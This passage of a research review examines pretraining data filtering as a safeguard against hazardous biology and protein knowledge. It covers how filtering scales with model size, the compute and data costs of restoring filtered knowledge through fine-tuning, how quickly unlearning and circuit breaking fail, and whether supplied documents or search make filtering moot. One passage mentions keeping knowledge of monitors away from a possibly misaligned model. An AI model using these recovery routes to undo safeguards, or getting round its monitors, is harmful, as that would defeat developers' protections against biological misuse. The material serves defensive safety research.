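The objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A model that is good at chemistry could probably infer why a reaction needs heat. It is much less likely to infer which of a thousand similar strains proved most infectious in an experiment, because the answer depends on a measurement. Chang and colleagues found that larger models rely more on passages that state a fact, which suggests that models don't simply come to infer facts instead of learning them from text as they grow. But the study tested ordinary facts in a model with 8 billion weights, not problems that a model could solve by reasoning at length.

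The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues gives the clearest sign that larger models infer more from related data. In the broadest filter tested, removing the non-viral relatives of viral proteins accounted for 14% of the effect on viral loss at 150 million parameters, 22% at 650 million and 33% at 3 billion.

So permitted data became more useful for learning about the removed subject as models grew. The trend still held, because the unfiltered models gained even more from the viral proteins themselves. But the result suggests that a developer may have to widen a filter as models grow just to keep the removed subject equally hard to learn. For text, that would mean removing more of the neighbouring science, which is the loss that worried Wei at Anthropic.

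As models grow, a filter's effect might also reverse sooner for skills than for facts. The quality filter that Fan and colleagues studied had a stable effect on science scores, but its effect on a reasoning task reversed in the larger model. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for medical facts will hold for hacking or scientific reasoning.

### Reports from much larger models

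Reports from companies with larger models are less favourable to filtering. Casper and colleagues say OpenAI researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights. Wei's account of Anthropic's internal work was also discouraging for narrow filters.

O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile OpenAI's negative result with the positive results from *Deep Ignorance* and from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, and calls for more public and fully transparent research.

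A reversal with scale could explain the gpt-oss result, but so could a weak or badly targeted filter. Casper and colleagues think that success may depend on the details of the filter, and OpenAI has not published how much text its filters removed. To show a reversal, OpenAI would have to apply the same filter to smaller models and find that it worked better on them. The result is a good reason not to expect any particular filter to work on a large model, but only weak evidence that filtering in general stops working at scale.

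Even if the trend did reverse, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful. A model without ready knowledge of a subject would have to reason through it step by step, which would give a monitor reading that reasoning more chances to notice a dangerous request. This argument is sensible when the model is closed and its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can leave out the monitor.

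### How far the tested models are from the frontier

If the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, they use over a million times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, about 170,000 times as much as Roland and colleagues' largest, and about 16,000 times as much as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The gap is smaller for protein models, where the largest ESM3 model has 98 billion weights, about 33 times as many as Maiwald and colleagues' largest model.

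A small error in the exponents can greatly change the predicted slowdown over a millionfold increase in compute. According to the formula, the slowdown grows about fourfold over that increase if b is 90% of a, and a thousandfold if b is half of a. Rathi and Radford estimated their curves from six model sizes, apparently with one run each, which is too little data to rule out a bend at either end. They suggest extending the scaling experiments beyond 7 billion weights, which would be useful but would still leave most of the range untested.

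Research on data quality offers an example of a more thorough study. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion weights on 23 versions of a corpus to find out how removing duplicates, filtering by simple rules and rewriting text with a language model change scaling curves. The main size comparisons in the three hazard studies involve fewer than 100 filtered and unfiltered models in total, across different subjects, filters and measures.

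A hazard study on the same scale could vary the filter's recall independently of model size and repeat each run enough times to estimate the exponents reliably. It could also keep the amount of hazardous text fixed in some runs and let it grow in others, to find out whether model size or the amount of hazardous text drives the trend in text models.

O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research want to study scaling laws for filtering but have lacked the compute, and that they hoped to do so in 2026, perhaps not until the second half. Neither group seems to have published such a study by early December 2026.

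## How cheaply filtered knowledge can be restored or supplied

Comparisons across model sizes mostly measure what a filtered model can do right after its developer trains it. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and any user can put the missing facts in a prompt. A filter's protection therefore also depends on how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge, and on how well the model can use facts it sees only in the prompt.

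### Initial and durable ignorance

A model's initial ignorance is how badly it does on the forget domain before anyone tampers with it. Its durable ignorance is how well that ignorance lasts through further training. Researchers usually measure durability by the tokens, compute or money needed to bring the model to the unfiltered model's level.

Safeguards can rank differently on how much knowledge they suppress at first and how well they resist fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model's loss on medical articles was 10.73, about three times as high as after token removal. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a chance of about one in 46,000, not much better than picking at random from the whole vocabulary, compared with roughly one in 35 after token removal. Unlearning therefore looked far more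 effective at first, but the unlearned model's loss fell sharply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning on medical text, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually.

The likely reason is that unlearning disrupts knowledge without removing most of it from the weights, so a little training undoes the disruption. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the new text. O'Brien and colleagues found further evidence when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. Someone who adapts an open model to their own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but probably would not undo filtering.

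### Recovery costs for text models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion weights, still scored below the unfiltered one at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Testing stopped at 305 million tokens, so the experiment does not show how much training full recovery takes.

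Maiwald and colleagues nonetheless treat this as the amount that reverses the filter, and estimate that it would cost less than $100. They put one run at about 10 hours on an H200, a data-centre processor, or $50 at $5 an hour. This is plausible. At about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, a run uses

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which an H200 running at a third of its top speed completes in about 11 hours. So $50 is a reasonable price for the test, though a full recovery may cost more. The difference matters little for safety, because even ten times as much training would cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

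They expect data to be a bigger obstacle than compute. Their fine-tuning text came ready-made from the WMDP project. Based on that project's cost, they think good text on a real hazard might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has tested how much worse an attack with cheaper data would be. The argument is weaker for subjects such as cybersecurity, where much of the relevant text is already public.

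Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery. More generally, the effort measured in a recovery test is only an upper limit on the effort required, because someone may find an easier method.

Filters against harmful propensities may be even less durable than filters against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. This is unsurprising, since a model needs little new information to start complying with harmful requests.

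Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, the model trained with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as many. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depends heavily on the type of filter.

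Document filtering has a much smaller advantage here than in *Deep Ignorance*, which reports that filtering outlasted methods applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. This may be partly because a model relearns to predict articles sooner than to answer questions. The filters, model sizes and alternative methods also differed.

Other methods applied during pretraining can make knowledge at least as hard to restore as document filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi increased the effort needed to recover knowledge up to 20-fold by adding suppression steps. Roland and colleagues deleted modules containing particular topics, and in a small test on children's stories, those topics were about as hard to relearn as filtered ones.

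### Recovery costs for protein models

Maiwald and colleagues provide the clearest data on how the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery changes with model size. They fine-tuned filtered protein models on the viral sequences that the filter had removed, and checked at intervals whether each model had caught up with the unfiltered model of the same size. Each range in the table runs from the last check before recovery to the first check after it. The figures are for the broadest filter and the loss on phages and unclassified viruses, which recovered relatively slowly.

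| Weights | Compute to recover, in 10¹⁸ operations | Tokens to recover, in billions | Share of pretraining tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | 0.25–0.42% |

For the largest model, this is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Models with 35 million weights or fewer had already recovered by the first check. The ability to predict the effects of viral mutations came back sooner and cost about $16 to $23 to restore in the largest model.

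These figures probably overstate the compute needed for the viruses of most concern. In the model with 650 million weights, restoring knowledge of proteins from pathogens on official control lists took only about a third as much compute as it did for phages and unclassified viruses. The filter had also done less damage to the model's knowledge of some groups, so there was less to restore.

On average, the recovery was nearly complete. After Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered model and the unfiltered one further on laboratory measurements, the two predicted viral mutations almost equally well. The recovered models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins. At 650 million weights, their loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than filtering had caused but would hardly deter an attacker interested in viruses.

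The costs do not include finding and preparing the sequences, most of which are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their models' knowledge carried over little between virus families, so controlling data looks more promising for proteins than it otherwise would.

Black and colleagues had already found that further training on excluded viruses improves some abilities of the genome model Evo 2. Their result does not show how much of the lost ability came back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

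### Why the trend with size depends on the unit

Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover filtered knowledge with a smaller share of their pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of pretraining tokens needed grows with model size, and describe this as contrary to the earlier finding. A given model uses about the same compute per token in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the two shares are nearly equal, and the choice of compute or tokens as the measure does not explain the different results.

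The main reason is that the two studies set their pretraining budgets differently. If recovery takes T tokens and pretraining took D, the share is T / D. Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so D grows tenfold when the number of weights does. The share then falls unless T also grows at least tenfold. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, so the share rises whenever T does.

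In the protein models, T grew 2- to 5-fold as the number of weights grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion. If D had grown in proportion to the weights and T had stayed the same, the share would have fallen there too.

Glarou and Jaggi's document filter shows how much the unit matters. They also pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight, and report how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to recover. The other rows are calculated from those numbers, again assuming six operations per weight per token.

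| Recovery cost after document filtering | 113 million weights | 1,030 million weights | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 | falls by about a quarter |
| Share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.00049% | falls 12-fold |
| Arithmetic operations | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | rises 7-fold |

The same experiment could therefore support the claim that larger models are much easier to restore, or that they are much harder. For security, the absolute amounts matter more than the share. The number of tokens measures how much text an attacker has to collect, and the number of operations measures how much computing time they have to pay for. The share measures how much less it takes to restore the knowledge than to pretrain a new model.

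The number of tokens needed to restore filtered knowledge also depends on how far the filter has set the model back. Larger protein models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they needed more tokens because the broadest filter had opened a larger gap in viral loss, 0.26 at 3 billion weights compared with 0.09 at 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues had at first expected the larger models to need fewer tokens.

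The text results fit the same explanation. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter damaged medical knowledge about equally at every model size, and larger models needed slightly fewer tokens to recover. Their token filter did more damage in larger models, which also needed more tokens to recover, although part of the increase in tokens may come from the stronger filter setting used for the largest model.

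The evidence that the number of tokens keeps rising in large protein models is weaker, because the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion weights overlap. Mutation prediction gives somewhat better evidence of a rise, since the compute figures for that task imply 0.13 to 0.26 billion tokens at 650 million weights and 0.26 to 0.39 billion at 3 billion.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring filtered knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Compute alone would create that obstacle only if larger models needed far more tokens to recover it. If a trillion-weight model recovered after the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, the run would cost about 145 times as much as the one in that paper, or roughly $7,000. That might stop a casual user but not a well-funded group.

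### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtered knowledge doesn't have to be restored to a model's weights if the model can use a document that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, non-experts would find hard, and anyone could easily answer after reading the abstract. They tested the models both without the abstracts ("closed-book") and with them ("open-book").

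The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Models with circuit breaking often failed it even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking also affects hazardous text in the prompt. The two methods therefore complement each other. A model with both also resisted prompts containing sample questions and answers better than one with filtering alone. But none of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

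The open-book test shows that a filtered model can still use documents it is given, but it does not show that documents make it as useful as an unfiltered model. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert with the right abstract. A real project might require someone to find the relevant papers, notice which ones are wrong, and combine facts from several papers. Background knowledge helps with all of these tasks, and a filter removes some of that knowledge.

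A stricter filter may also make it harder for a model to use text it is given. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. But those models were small, and the researchers did not give them documents containing the answers.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction. Filtering may also be less effective for these models, because a user could supply the viral proteins that the developer left out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues did not include such a model in their experiments.

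### Whether search tools make filtering pointless

In the dispute over how useful filtered models would remain, Jerry Wei of Anthropic said he expected filtering to become less reliable, partly because a model with a search tool can find relevant documents itself. It hardly matters whether a model remembers a fact it can look up in seconds. O'Brien and colleagues accept that search may weaken filtering when harmful information is easy to find.

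They also argue that a model adds little danger in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool without it. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats web pages, but much weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, write code and plan a long task, since access to the papers does not give a person the skill or time to use them. The danger then comes from the model's general ability, which a filter is designed to preserve.

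Filtering still matters where the model has no search tool or the information is not online. For example, a company may run a model on an isolated network or let it search only approved documents. Filtering could be especially useful there for knowledge that might help a misaligned model, such as how its monitors work, because the company can also keep that information out of the documents the model can reach. This approach is little help with open-weight models, since whoever downloads the model decides which tools to connect.

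Filtering can also make misuse easier to detect. Rathi and Radford expect a filtered model to reason at greater length, which gives monitors more text to examine. They think this also makes safety classifiers harder to fool with a jailbreak. Searches should also make misuse easier to detect when the developer runs the model, because the developer can screen both the queries and the pages returned.

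For closed models, the ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The company would not have to train a second model and could withdraw access at any time. This arrangement would probably work best for facts the model can look up. It might not suit a biologist who needs the model to understand the subject deeply, and it would add little protection if other users could find the same documents through a web search.
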